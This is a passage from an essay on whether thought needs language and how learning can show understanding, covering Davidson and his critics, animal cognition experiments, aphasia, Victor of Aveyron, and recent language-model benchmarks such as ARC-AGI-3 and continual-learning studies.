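The American philosopher Norman Malcolm used a dog as his example of an animal that thinks. In the story, which Davidson repeats in "Rational Animals", the dog is chasing the neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, rears up against the oak and barks into the branches. Most people watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Malcolm agreed, though according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* he denied that the dog could entertain the thought, as a person does when something suddenly occurs to her.

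Davidson asks what exactly the dog is supposed to think. The oak may also be the oldest tree in sight and the tree the cat climbed last time. A woman who doesn't know that the oak is the oldest tree can believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree, and we can usually tell from what she says which she believes. Nothing the dog does seems to settle which description is right. Davidson adds that to have any belief about a cat, the dog would need many other beliefs, such as that cats are living things and go on existing when out of sight. He doubts that we could have grounds for crediting an animal without language with all of them.

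The philosopher David Armstrong replied that when we say what a dog believes, we normally mean only to identify the situation its belief is about, and we leave open how the dog thinks of it. Experiments can also narrow down how the dog thinks of it. If the dog barks just as eagerly up a lamp post with a cat on top, it matters little to the dog whether the thing the cat climbed is a tree. The demand for background beliefs causes trouble for people too, because no two people agree about everything to do with cats, yet they can have beliefs about the same cat.

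### Davidson's main argument

Davidson thought these difficulties should make us less confident about what animals believe. He had a separate argument that they believe nothing:

1. Wanting, hoping, fearing and intending all depend on beliefs, so a creature that does any of these things has beliefs.
2. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
3. To have the concept of belief, a creature must grasp that it can be mistaken, because beliefs are the kind of thing that can be false.
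4. Only a creature that interprets the speech of others can grasp that it can be mistaken.
5. A creature without language therefore has no beliefs, and no wants, hopes, fears or intentions either.

Critics ask why a believer must have the concept of belief, and why acquiring that concept requires speech. Few dispute that wants and fears require beliefs, or that understanding what belief is requires understanding error.

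Davidson's answer to the first of these questions relies on surprise. Suppose he believes there is a coin in his pocket, reaches in and finds nothing. To be surprised, he says, he must notice a contrast between his earlier belief and his present one, so he must have a belief about a belief. And anyone with beliefs must be capable of surprise, since any belief about the world may turn out to be wrong.

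Peter Carruthers describes a kind of surprise that doesn't require thoughts about thoughts. One part of the mind holds the information that there is a coin in the pocket, and the senses deliver information that there isn't. A mechanism detects the conflict, releases chemicals that heighten alertness, widens the eyes and turns attention to the pocket. Being surprised is being aware of these changes. Both pieces of information are about the pocket rather than about a belief. In the same way, if the cat miaowed from the maple, Malcolm's dog could leave the oak and run there without thinking that it had been wrong.

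In *Davidson on Believers* (2015), Adina Roskies raises the case of infants. In a 1992 experiment, Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a toy, put it behind a screen and, as they watched, added a second. When the screen came down, the infants, who could not yet speak, looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two, and so seemed surprised by the single toy. Roskies considers the reply that the infants had at least an immature capacity for language. She answers that monkeys and apes, which never develop that capacity, also look longer at outcomes that violate their expectations.

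Davidson could say that a long look is not surprise in his sense, since an infant may stare at something merely because it is odd. That would protect his premise but make surprise useless as a test. If only a creature that can talk about its beliefs can show that it is surprised in his sense, we have to know whether it has language before we can tell whether it is surprised.

Roskies's more general objection is that Davidson needs "the concept of belief" to mean two things. One is the ability to understand that somebody else has a false belief, which psychologists test with stories like the one about the mislabelled bag of popcorn. Most children pass such tests at about four, but two-year-olds already say what they want and where they think the ball is. Either they have beliefs without the concept, or they acquired it earlier than the tests suggest. Some psychologists think that infants understand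 false beliefs before they can talk, although attempts to repeat those experiments have had mixed results. If infants do understand them, the concept does not depend on speech. The other, weaker meaning is an appreciation that the world can differ from how one took it to be. Every believer plausibly has the concept in this sense, but Wynn's infants seem to have it too. Davidson's argument looks sound only if the concept has the weaker meaning when he says that every believer has it and the stronger meaning when he says that it needs language.

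Davidson had answers to some of this. He granted that our best way of explaining what dogs do is to talk about what they believe and want. But an observer who did not know how a heat-seeking missile works might also need to explain it that way, and the missile would still have no beliefs. In "The Emergence of Thought" (1997) he also admitted that we lack a good vocabulary for the stages between a creature with no thoughts and one with a full set. This admission makes his conclusion less dramatic. If a five-month-old infant is at an intermediate stage, a dog may be too, and the question becomes what creatures at that stage can do.

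### Whether it takes a speaker to discover error

A lone creature can make mistakes, such as running from a harmless shadow. Davidson asks how it could come to think of them *as* mistakes, rather than as things that went badly. His answer is *triangulation*, in which two creatures react to the same object and also to each other's reactions. When their reactions differ, they have something to compare, and each can get the idea that an object is one way regardless of what anyone thinks about it. Davidson held that only creatures who communicate in language can get the idea this way.

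Roskies sees nothing in Davidson's triangulation that requires words, since two animals hunting the same prey also react to it and to each other. She also doubts that triangulation could be the source of the idea of an objective world, because I can compare my reaction with yours only if I already take you to be part of a world outside my mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a simpler objection from Robert Lurz. We attribute beliefs to dogs all the time based on their behaviour. Even if we are never justified in doing so, we are able to do it, so Davidson has given no reason why a dog could not attribute beliefs to another dog in the same way.

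Experiments have tested whether apes understand what others see and believe. In 2000, Brian Hare and colleagues reported that low-ranking chimpanzees went for food that a dominant chimpanzee could not see and tended to leave food that it could. In 2016, Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed apes films in which a man saw something hidden in one place and was away when somebody moved it, and tracked the apes' eyes as he came back. Among apes that looked at either hiding place, 20 of 30 in one film and 17 of 22 in another looked first at the one where the man would wrongly expect to find it. These apes seemed to anticipate an action based on a false belief, but they may instead have followed a rule about behaviour, that people look for things where they last saw them.

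### How to read beliefs from behaviour

Jonathan Bennett rejects Davidson's conclusion and thinks it is literally true that many animals have beliefs and wants. In *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition* (1978), he describes the main obstacle to finding out which beliefs and wants an animal has. We can tell what it believes from what it does only if we know what it wants, and we can tell what it wants only if we know what it believes.

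We can explain any single action with an absurd belief if we add a suitable desire. Bennett, in *How to read minds in behavior* (1991), gives the example of an animal that screams when an eagle appears. Perhaps it wants to eat the eagle and thinks a scream will make the eagle drop dead. Bennett limits such explanations in two ways. An animal's beliefs must fit its surroundings and what its senses can detect, which we can check separately. Its basic desires must stay much the same from day to day, apart from changes we can explain, as when a hungry animal has just eaten. If the animal ignores a dead eagle at its feet an hour later, it probably didn't want to eat one. We couldn't predict the behaviour of animals whose desires changed rapidly and without outward sign, but evolution has produced no such animals.

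The next condition, which Bennett put to Dennett, is that no single mechanical rule should cover all the cases. Suppose the animal screams at a dark patch in the sky, a certain smell, a rustle in the grass and dozens of other things that share only the fact that each is evidence of a predator. The simplest account then has to mention that the animal takes there to be a predator nearby.

We need still richer evidence to credit an animal with thoughts about thoughts. Suppose the screamer's companions run, climb or freeze, depending on where they are. The simplest explanation is that the screamer has learned that companions don't get eaten when it screams. That is simpler than saying it wants them to *believe* that there is a predator, which is in turn simpler than saying it has a separate wish about what each companion should do. Bennett concludes that the information must have uses with no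 common result. He imagines an object that animals can eat, shelter under or use to crack coconuts. If one animal called to tell others about this object and they then used it in all these ways, we would have reason to say that the caller wanted to give them a belief. Bennett knew of no animal that did anything so varied. Krupenye's apes do not meet this standard either, because they only had to predict where a man would search.

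### Thoughts that only language can show

In his 1988 address, Bennett returns to the idea that animals have beliefs only about what is present and particular. He suggests that only language could show otherwise. A language can do so if it has something like a past tense, words such as "all" and words such as "believe". His evidence for this limit is that it is hard to find behaviour that would reveal any other kind of belief.

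Bennett gives the example of a kicked dog that hides from a man who looks like its attacker. To behave this way, the dog need only believe that this man is dangerous. A belief that it was kicked would affect what it does now only if it also believed that people who look like attackers are dangerous, and it cannot show either of those beliefs separately. A speaker can express the first alone by saying "Somebody kicked me yesterday." In *Rationality*, Bennett inferred that the dog can have neither the belief about the past nor the general one, because states that behaviour could never reveal separately are not separate states.

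In 1998, Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson published what may be the best counterexample. They let scrub jays hide peanuts and wax worms in trays of sand. Jays prefer fresh worms to peanuts. Jays that had learned that worms rot searched mainly for worms four hours after hiding their food, but mainly for peanuts after 124 hours. Jays that had never come across rotten worms still looked for worms after the longer wait. So the birds' choices depended on what they had hidden, where and how long ago, and on something they had learned about worms in general.

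Bennett could still say that the bird believes only that the food over there is bad by now. Dennett, in *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994), raises the same doubt about a dog that digs up a bone. The dog's memory plainly works, but it may not recall burying the bone, just as someone may know a politician's name without recalling when he learned it. Dennett suggests showing a chimpanzee an event that doesn't matter at the time and seeing whether it can use what it saw when something later makes the event important. The jays did not face this test, because they had good reason to keep track of the food as they hid it. But they do show that an animal's choices can depend on when something happened, which is somewhat more than the kicked dog shows.

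General thoughts pose a similar problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes honeybees that learned to fly down whichever corridor matched the colour at the entrance. When the experimenters replaced the colours with smells, the bees chose the matching smell. They had learned something as general as "choose the same". But following a general rule differs from thinking that something holds in all cases, and a bee gives no sign of thinking that.

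The philosopher José Bermúdez argues that thinking about thoughts requires language. To think about a thought, he says, one has to hold it in mind as an object, and the only way to do that is with a sentence that expresses it. Bennett is sure that having a thought is connected with being able to show it, but he admits that he doesn't know how. This leaves a gap in his case, because if a creature couldn't show its thoughts about the past without speech, its failure to show them is poor evidence that it has none.

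### Rats and a food gone bad

If Davidson is right, no animal without language does anything because of what it believes and wants. Dickinson's rats, which stopped working for a food that had made them ill, seem to be counterexamples. In a 1981 version of the experiment, Christopher Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. Pellets of a second kind arrived from time to time whatever the rats did. The experimenters then made each rat ill after it had eaten one of the two kinds, so that it would no longer eat that kind. When they gave the rats the lever again, it delivered no pellets.

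All the rats had the same experience of pressing and being rewarded, and all had been ill. If reward only strengthens the action it follows, they should have pressed equally often. But the rats that had developed an aversion to the pellets they used to work for pressed less than those that had developed an aversion to the free ones. They must have combined two things they had learned on separate occasions, that pressing produces these pellets and that these pellets are bad.

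Dickinson's group later ruled out the possibility that the lever had come to remind the rats of the pellets and so put them off. They used a single pole that rats pushed left for one food and right for another. The rats avoided mainly the direction that had produced the devalued food. The sight of the pole could not explain this, because the pole was the same for both foods.

Adams also found in 1982 that rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever pressed less when the pellets lost their value, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing for pellets they would not eat. The longer training had turned an action into a habit. This makes the result from the shorter training more convincing, because it shows how rats behave when the value of the food does not guide them.

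The experimenters changed the food's value without changing what the rats had learned about the lever, and the rats' behaviour changed as it should if they had separate states for each. Davidson could say that talk of beliefs is only a useful way to describe the rats, as it is for the heat-seeking missile. But we can drop that talk once we learn how the missile works, while an explanation of how a rat works will still need to mention the two states. Like Carruthers's bees, the rats have reasons in the modest sense, but they may be unable to ask whether a reason is any good.

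### Chimpanzees that change their minds

Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues asked a question closer to that one in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, published in *Science* in 2025. They ran five experiments, each with about twenty chimpanzees, at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda. Typically, food was in one of two boxes. A chimpanzee got a clue pointing to one box and chose, then got a clue pointing to the other and could choose again. Some clues were strong, such as seeing food through a window in the box, and others were weaker, such as hearing something rattle when the experimenter shook the box.

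The chimpanzees tended to switch boxes when the stronger clue came second and keep their choice when it came first, so they were not just following the latest clue. To test whether they remembered the weaker clue or only followed the most vivid one, the researchers used three boxes, with a strong clue for one, a weak clue for another and none for the third. When the researchers took away the box with the strong clue, the chimpanzees preferred the one with the weak clue, so they had remembered it. They also gave more weight to new evidence, such as the sound of a second piece of food dropping into a box, than to repeated evidence.

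In the last experiment, the researchers undermined a clue that the chimpanzees had already used. They revealed, for example, that the rattling had come from a stone or that the food in the window was only a picture. The chimpanzees then became more likely to change their choice. A fixed ranking of sights above sounds cannot explain this, because the animal had already seen the "food" and the new information changed whether that sight was evidence of real food.

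Schleihauf and colleagues interpret the chimpanzees as reflecting on their evidence, but an animal could make some of the same choices without thinking about its own beliefs. Suppose a rattle makes the left box four times as likely as the right to hold the food, and a glimpse of food makes the right box twenty times as likely as the left. Together they favour the right by 20 ÷ 4, or 5 to 1, whichever clue came first. An animal that kept a running total would switch to the right box if the glimpse came second and stay with it if the glimpse came first, as the chimpanzees did. If the glimpse then turned out to have been of a picture, the odds should go back to 4 to 1 for the left. An animal that had kept only the total could not know how much to adjust it, because it would also need to remember the clues that led to its conclusion.

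If the chimpanzees did this, they kept track of their reasons as well as their conclusions, which is more than a rat has to do in the devaluation experiments. But they may have treated the picture as one more clue, a sign that the box held no food. Remembering a rattle also involves only a thought about the box, not one about a belief. So the study is stronger evidence against Davidson's conclusion than against Bennett's suggestion about thoughts about thoughts. The chimpanzees changed their minds when the evidence changed, and if that isn't enough for having a belief, it is hard to say what a creature without language could do that would be enough.

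### People who have lost language

In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues reported on three men with *aphasia*, the loss or impairment of language through brain damage. The men had extensive damage to the left side of the brain, and their grammar was so impaired that they could not reliably tell who did what to whom in sentences like "Ann loves Bob" and "Bob loves Ann". Yet they could add, subtract, multiply and divide. They solved both 59 − 13 and 13 − 59, where the order of the numbers matters just as the order of the names does in those sentences, and they could work through sums with brackets inside brackets.

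In an earlier study by Varley and Michael Siegal, published in 2000, one of the men had passed tests of whether he understood other people's false beliefs, although he could not have put such a thought into a sentence. This is a problem for Bermúdez, at least if holding a thought in mind means having a sentence for it available at the time.

Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson combined such cases with brain imaging in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024). The brain areas that respond when people understand or produce sentences respond little or not at all when the same people do arithmetic, solve logical problems or think about what somebody else believes. Some people also have good language but poor reasoning. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for thought.

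Linguists in Chomsky's tradition reply that these brain areas may handle producing and taking in sentences, while the grammar used in thought lies elsewhere. It is hard to see what would refute this, but it wouldn't help Davidson, whose argument is about speech between people. Other critics point out that many patients do have trouble thinking. Juliana Baldo and colleagues found in 2005 that stroke patients with worse language tended to do worse at sorting cards by a rule they had to discover. Large strokes often damage several abilities at once, which could explain the link. Even if losing language makes some problems harder, Varley's three men show that a person can calculate with very little grammar.

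People who acquire aphasia in adulthood, however, have already learned to talk. Dennett raised this difficulty about Brother John, a French-Canadian monk whose epileptic seizures left him unable to understand or produce words, even silently, for minutes or hours. During a seizure he could still work a tape recorder and make sense of what was going on around him, but Dennett argued that he had learned such skills with the help of words. Thinking without language may be like waterskiing barefoot, which is possible only for a while and after much practice with skis. Dennett had a similar worry about deaf adults who have never learned a language, since their ancestors' long use of language may have shaped their brains.

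Aphasia thus shows that people can reason without using language at the time, while rats, jays and chimpanzees show that a creature can have beliefs without ever having had a language. The two kinds of evidence support each other only up to a point. The men with aphasia had far more complex thoughts than any rat, but they had once been speakers, and no animal that never had a language has worked through a sum with brackets. Davidson can keep his conclusion by reserving the word "belief" for creatures that have the concept of belief. We would then need another word for the state that leads a rat to stop pressing a lever or a chimpanzee to change boxes, and that state would explain what they do as beliefs explain what people do.

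### What language adds

Some thought is possible without language, but Dennett thinks language changes thought a great deal. He sorts creatures by how they find effective actions. The simplest have only what natural selection built into them. Others try things out and repeat whatever gets rewarded, which is risky because the first mistake may be fatal. A third group tests possible actions in their heads before trying them. People do this too, but they also use tools that others have made. A pair of scissors lets someone do clever things without having to invent scissors, and Dennett, following the psychologist Richard Gregory, regards words as tools of this kind. Words give people the results of others' thinking. They also let people follow a long train of thought, review their mistakes and ask one another for reasons.

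Dennett asks his audience to imagine a man climbing a rope with a plastic dustbin over his head, which nobody finds difficult. A laboratory chimpanzee knows about men, ropes, climbing and dustbins, but Dennett wonders whether it could ever put them together in this way without someone's words to prompt it. He is surer about a cartoon in which one hippopotamus tells another that it keeps thinking it's Tuesday. No hippopotamus could think that, he says, because a creature needs names for the days to have the idea of Tuesday.

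Some direct evidence suggests that symbols can change what an animal can think. Roskies cites a 1997 study by Roger Thompson, Sarah Boysen and a colleague, in which chimpanzees had to match pairs of objects by the relation between their members. For example, a chimpanzee shown two identical objects had to choose another identical pair over a pair of different objects. Chimpanzees that had learned to associate one token with "same" and another with "different" succeeded, while those with no training in symbols failed. Crows have since solved such problems without tokens, so symbols are not always necessary, but learning them seems to have enabled the chimpanzees to succeed. The chimpanzees must already have been able to tell identical objects from different ones, or they could not have learned what the tokens were for.

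## Learnability: whether the creature can be taught

A creature that nobody has taught can look just like one that can't learn, as the chimpanzees with no training in symbols did. Unlike a test of conversation, which can rely on what a creature says now, a test of learnability has to find out what it could learn to do.

### La Mettrie's ape

In *Man a Machine* (1747), the French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie proposed teaching an ape language. He would choose a large one with an intelligent face, neither too young nor too old, and send it to Johann Conrad Amman, a Swiss doctor famous for teaching deaf pupils to speak, read and write, or to an equally good teacher. La Mettrie thought an ape would have an advantage over those pupils because it can hear as well as see, and it already copies many gestures. He didn't dare say whether its vocal organs could form words, but he would be surprised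 if they never could. He wrote that an ape that learned a language would be "a perfect man, a little gentleman".

La Mettrie was so hopeful because he thought signs had made human beings what they are, and that before language they were one kind of animal among others. He compares people without language to a child who cannot count the bits of wood in its hand until somebody attaches a different sign to each. He says a geometer learned to do proofs much as a monkey learned to take its little hat off and put it on. But although he thought even the best brain would be wasted without education, he also thought no school could help a brain that was not built to take in ideas.

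Keith Gunderson (1964), in *Descartes, La Mettrie, Language, And Machines*, argues that La Mettrie never fully understood the argument he was answering. If a slight physical defect explains why apes don't speak, Descartes was wrong to assume that some animals have vocal organs comparable to ours, and La Mettrie needed to challenge that assumption openly. Gunderson does credit him with the right goal. La Mettrie repeats a story, which John Locke had believed, about a parrot that held a rational conversation, and he wanted something closer to that from his ape than mimicry. An ape that only pronounced words would not have answered Descartes, who already held that parrots can do this without thought.

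In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes came close to running La Mettrie's experiment. They brought up a chimpanzee called Viki in their home and spent years teaching her to speak, at first by shaping her lips with their hands. She managed about four words, including "mama" and "cup". Her throat may not have been the main obstacle. In 2016 Tecumseh Fitch, Asif Ghazanfar and colleagues X-rayed a macaque as it called, ate and yawned, and calculated that its vocal tract could produce enough different vowels for intelligible speech. They concluded that monkeys lack a brain that can control their vocal tract for speech.

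Descartes was therefore closer to the truth about the organs of speech. But the brain is an organ too, and he had no good reason to ignore it and conclude that people have an immaterial soul. The difference is probably physical, as La Mettrie thought, but he was probably wrong that a good teacher could remove it.

### Victor of Aveyron

Half a century after La Mettrie's book, doctors in Paris disagreed over whether a boy, later known as Victor, could be taught. Three hunters had caught him in the woods of La Caune, in southern France, when he was eleven or twelve. He did not speak. He escaped, spent a freezing winter in the hills in a ragged shirt, and then walked into a house. In 1800 the authorities had him brought to Paris.

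Jean Itard, the doctor who took charge of the boy, described the case in an 1801 memoir, reprinted in *Mémoire et rapport sur Victor de l'Aveyron* (2011). Philippe Pinel, France's leading authority on mental illness, had already examined the boy. Pinel found that his eyes never settled on anything, that he ignored loud noises and music, and that he could not open a door or climb on a chair to reach food. Pinel saw no difference between him and children at the Bicêtre hospital whose "idiocy" doctors considered incurable. He concluded, though with some doubt, that the boy could not be taught.

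Itard accepted Pinel's description but thought Victor had simply never been taught. Local people had seen him running naked in the woods more than five years before his capture, and he had 23 scars, some of which looked like animal bites. Itard worked out that Victor had lived alone for about seven of his twelve years. He reasoned that someone with that past would have only the few ideas he needed in the woods, and compared him to a child of ten or twelve months who also had bad habits to lose. Itard noticed too that Victor barely reacted to one pistol shot and ignored a second, yet always turned round at the sound of a nut. Victor's hearing was better than Pinel supposed, but he paid attention only to what mattered to him.

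Victor's early lessons mostly relied on consequences. Each morning Itard had him left in the cold beside his clothes, and after a few days he put them on himself. Some of his other behavior is harder to explain as training. Once, when his bath was too cool, he kept testing it with his fingertips, but his governess, Madame Guérin, was not convinced that anything was wrong. He seized her hand and plunged it into the water. He may only have wanted her to feel the same discomfort, but it looks like he was giving her evidence without words.

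Victor learned written words better than speech. Itard tried to teach him to ask for milk by saying *lait*, the French word for it, but Victor said it only after he had the milk, seemingly from pleasure. He learned to spell LAIT in metal letters, and about a week later he took those letters, unprompted, to a house where he was usually given milk and arranged them on the table. According to *Wild and isolated children and the critical age issue for language learning*, he went on to learn verbs such as "eat" and "throw" from cards and could eventually write the words from memory. Itard worked with him for five years, tried once more to teach him to speak, and gave up.

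So Pinel was wrong that nobody could teach the boy anything, and Itard was wrong if he expected schooling to make up for everything. But we can't tell from the case why Victor learned no more than he did. He may have missed the years in which children learn to speak, or he may have had a disability from the start, which may also explain his years in the woods. According to Dortier's *Les enfants sauvages* (2019), the historian Thierry Gineste concluded from the archives that Victor was abandoned at about six, probably because he did not speak. The psychologist Uta Frith has suggested that Victor was autistic.

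A third possibility is that Itard taught him the wrong thing. Victor lived at an institution for deaf children, many of whom signed, but Itard kept trying to make him talk. A failed lesson is evidence about a pupil only if we can rule out a bad choice of lesson, and nobody could do that in advance for a child like Victor or for an ape.

Itard's work with Victor mattered despite its mixed result. A nineteenth-century medical article, *Causes, Cure, and Prevention of Idiocy*, accepted that Victor was an "idiot" but credited Itard with showing that such a child could be educated "in some degree". Guillaume Ferrus opened a school for similar children in Paris in 1828, and others followed.

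### What each kind of learning shows

Almost anything alive can learn something, so the test depends on what kind of learning we require. The simplest kind is *habituation*, in which a creature responds less and less to something that keeps happening without consequence. In 2016 Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour made slime moulds cross a bridge coated with quinine to reach food. The moulds hesitated at first, but after several days they crossed about as fast as they crossed a clean bridge. After two days without quinine, they hesitated again. A slime mould is a single cell with no nervous system, and we don't need to suppose it had concluded that quinine was harmless.

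The vervet monkeys that stopped answering false alarms may also have merely habituated. Jonathan Bennett says their behaviour would not trouble even the most hardened follower of B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who explained behaviour by rewards and punishments. But his principle for them, "If it doesn't work, drop it", does not specify what "it" is, and the details of the experiments bear on that question. Vervets have two different-sounding calls, a "wrr" and a "chutter", for the approach of another group. When Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth repeatedly played one monkey's wrr with no other group nearby, listeners stopped responding to it and also largely ignored the same monkey's chutter. They still responded when a different monkey chuttered. Monkeys that had stopped responding to an individual's false leopard alarms still took notice of its eagle alarms.

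The monkeys had therefore stopped responding to something more like what this caller signals about other groups, rather than to a sound or a caller. Habituation to a noise doesn't explain that. The result doesn't refute Bennett, though, because a monkey that has often heard both calls before the same event may connect them, so that what it learns about one carries over to the other. A monkey could also respond this way without thinking that its neighbour is lying. But the monkeys were sorting calls by what they were about, which a slime mould cannot do.

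*Conditioning* is a change of behaviour through repeated pairing, reward or punishment, with no need to grasp a message. A famous rule for it, published by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner in 1972, makes learning depend on surprise:

change in expectation = learning rate × (what happened − what all the cues together predicted)

Suppose food counts as 1, the learning rate is 0.2 and a light always comes before food. The animal's expectation on seeing the light rises from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.36, then to 0.488, and continues towards 1. If a tone is later added to the light, the animal already expects the food because of the light, so the food is no surprise and the animal learns next to nothing about the tone. Experiments on many species have found this effect, which is called *blocking*.

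People and pigeons sometimes learn in much the same pattern. Wasserman (2018), in *Are There Minding Machines?*, describes an experiment in which pigeons saw pairs of signals, either A with X or B with X. In every condition, half of the trials with X ended in food. Yet the better A and B predicted whether food would come, the less the pigeons pecked at X. He then gave students the same arrangement as a puzzle about a patient's allergies, with shrimp, strawberries and peanuts in place of the signals. Their ratings of the food that replaced X fell in the same way.

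Wasserman concludes that simple principles of association can explain both results. He takes seriously William James's warning that similar results need not come from similar processes, but he thinks it unlikely that the results from two species would vary together across five conditions by chance. This is a fair argument for a shared process, at least in tasks of this sort. It also counts against treating conditioning as a sign of understanding, since a program of a few lines can follow the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Unlike the pigeons, though, the students could have changed their ratings at once if the experimenter had told them that the patient had eaten peanuts for years without trouble.

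*Imitation* is quicker than trial and error, but it's a poor guide to what the learner has grasped. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children of three and four how to get a reward out of a box, including some actions that did nothing. The chimpanzees copied everything when the box was opaque, but when it was transparent and they could see that a stick poked into the top never touched the reward, they tended to leave that step out. The children copied it even when the box was transparent. They may have assumed that an adult who does something on purpose has a reason for it, which would be sensible for a creature that learns so much from others. If we judged by how faithfully they copied, we would misjudge which of them was paying attention to how the box worked.

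In *instruction*, a teacher conveys what to do or what is true, and the learner can use it before any reward arrives. Someone who hears that the red berries are poisonous can avoid them without eating one first. The learner must understand the message, so instruction requires some of the understanding we are testing for. Kanzi the bonobo met this condition when he obeyed requests he had never heard before.

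Learning from a *stated reason* requires more. If a boy's mother tells him not to touch the pan, he may leave it alone for ever. If she adds that it has just come off the stove, he can work out that he shouldn't touch the kettle either, and that the pan will be safe by evening. He can also see that she is wrong if the stove has been off all day. Small children have some of this ability. In experiments that the psychologist Melissa Koenig published in 2012, preschoolers preferred to learn from a speaker who gave a good reason for a claim, such as having looked, over one who gave a bad reason, such as wanting it to be true.

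This kind of learning best supports a claim of understanding, because the learner uses the reason to decide how far the lesson extends. But requiring it is unfair to any creature without language. Dickinson's rats put two lessons together without anyone telling them that the pellets had gone bad.

### Turing's child machine

Turing wanted to start with a child machine because he hoped a child's mind would be easier to program than an adult's. He guessed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If the first child machine learned poorly, the experimenter would change it and try again. This process would resemble evolution but be faster, because the experimenter can trace the cause of a weakness.

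Turing tried this with one machine and taught it a few things, but he considered his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. His argument about the limits of reward and punishment is more useful. If a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of them given. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take a great many blows to learn it. Because conditioning alone is too slow, Turing also wanted teachers to be able to give the machine orders in a symbolic language.

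Turing also expected that the teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside the pupil. The same is true of people who train today's language models, but the training is otherwise unlike the education he described. Meta trained LLaMa-3.1-405B on more than 15 trillion tokens. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, according to an estimate from BabyLM, a competition to train models on realistic amounts of text. If a token counts roughly as a word, the model was trained on about 150,000 times as many words as a child hears by that age.

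### Learning new games

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the software engineer who created the ARC tests, defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its *priors* (what was built in), its experience and how far each task departs from what it has met. Roughly, a task counts for more when it is harder to generalise to, and for less when the system needed more priors and experience to master it. Skill alone proves little on this view, because developers can raise it as far as they like by adding data or built-in knowledge. If two chess players start with the same knowledge and reach the same level, one after a hundred games and the other after a million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

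Chollet's organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to measure this in machines. It consists of small games played on a coloured grid, without instructions. The player has to press keys, see what changes, work out the goal and then reach it. People solve every game. A system's score depends on whether it finishes and on how many actions it takes compared with people. If a person completes a level in ten actions, a machine that takes a hundred scores about 1% on that level.

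At the release, the best model scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the *harness*, the software that shows the model the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls how much of the earlier play it can still consult. The Foundation obtained 62.7% with its standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and uses this score for comparisons with other models. The 99.9% came from a second harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts.

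Both scores are from the same model, so about 37 points depended on the software around it. Comparing different companies' models requires using the same software for each, but the higher score is still evidence about whether a machine can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. People also play better when they can remember what they have tried, and we still credit them with discovering the rules if they take notes.

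The score is weaker evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense. It counts the actions a model takes in the game but not the experience it brings, and Astra had been trained on a vast amount of material before the test. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that material resembled the test. People bring experience too, including a childhood of handling objects and, if priors count, the results of evolution, but they did not need anything like 15 trillion words. The Foundation says it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The scores do rule out the confident view, still reasonable in the spring, that such models can only repeat skills they already have.

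### Learning that lasts

Astra works out a game's rules through *in-context learning*, which, unlike training, doesn't change its weights, so it loses the rules unless the harness keeps a record of them.

Learning from examples in a prompt and learning by changing weights are more alike than they sound. In *Learning without training* (2025), Benoit Dherin and colleagues at Google proved that, in a simplified version of a language model's basic unit, adding examples to the prompt has the same effect on the output as leaving them out and making a particular small change to the weights. For example, a weight of 2 turns an input of 3 into 6. If the examples raise the input to 4.5, the output is 9, the same as an input of 3 with a weight of 3. However, the equivalent weight change is different for every prompt and disappears when the prompt is removed.

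Models can also learn much less from a prompt than their fluency suggests. *CL-bench*, published by Shihan Dou and colleagues in February 2026, contains 1,899 tasks based on long documents with information the models should not have seen in training, such as the rules of an invented system. Ten leading models completed 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, completed 23.7%. An answer counted only if it satisfied every item on a checklist written by experts, so a model could learn much of a document and still fail. Stronger models have since replaced these.

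Changing the weights has the opposite drawback, because learning new things can erase what the model learned before. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then tested it on questions about other things. Its score on those questions fell by 89% when training could alter all the weights, but by only 11% when they added a memory layer and altered just the entries most relevant to the new facts. In January 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues tried to turn what a model learns from its prompt into lasting changes in its weights. They gave a model a worked example in the prompt, then trained the same model to respond the same way without the example. It learned new skills better than with ordinary training on examples and lost less of what it already knew.

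A test of understanding should not require lasting learning. Henry Molaison, long known as H.M., lost the ability to form lasting memories of facts and events after a brain operation in 1953. He could hold a conversation and follow an explanation, but he soon forgot that it had taken place. Nobody who met him doubted that he understood what they said. He could still learn a skill without knowing it. In 1962 the psychologist Brenda Milner reported that he had got steadily better over three days at tracing a star in a mirror, though he did not remember having done it before.

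Despite Molaison's case, understanding does require some learning. Someone who could not retain anything new for even a few seconds would lose the beginning of a sentence before its end, and could not follow it. A language model has this minimal ability to retain new information. Molaison had also spent 27 years learning before his operation, and some philosophers think that a past of this kind is what gives a thought its meaning.

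### Whether a thinker must have a past

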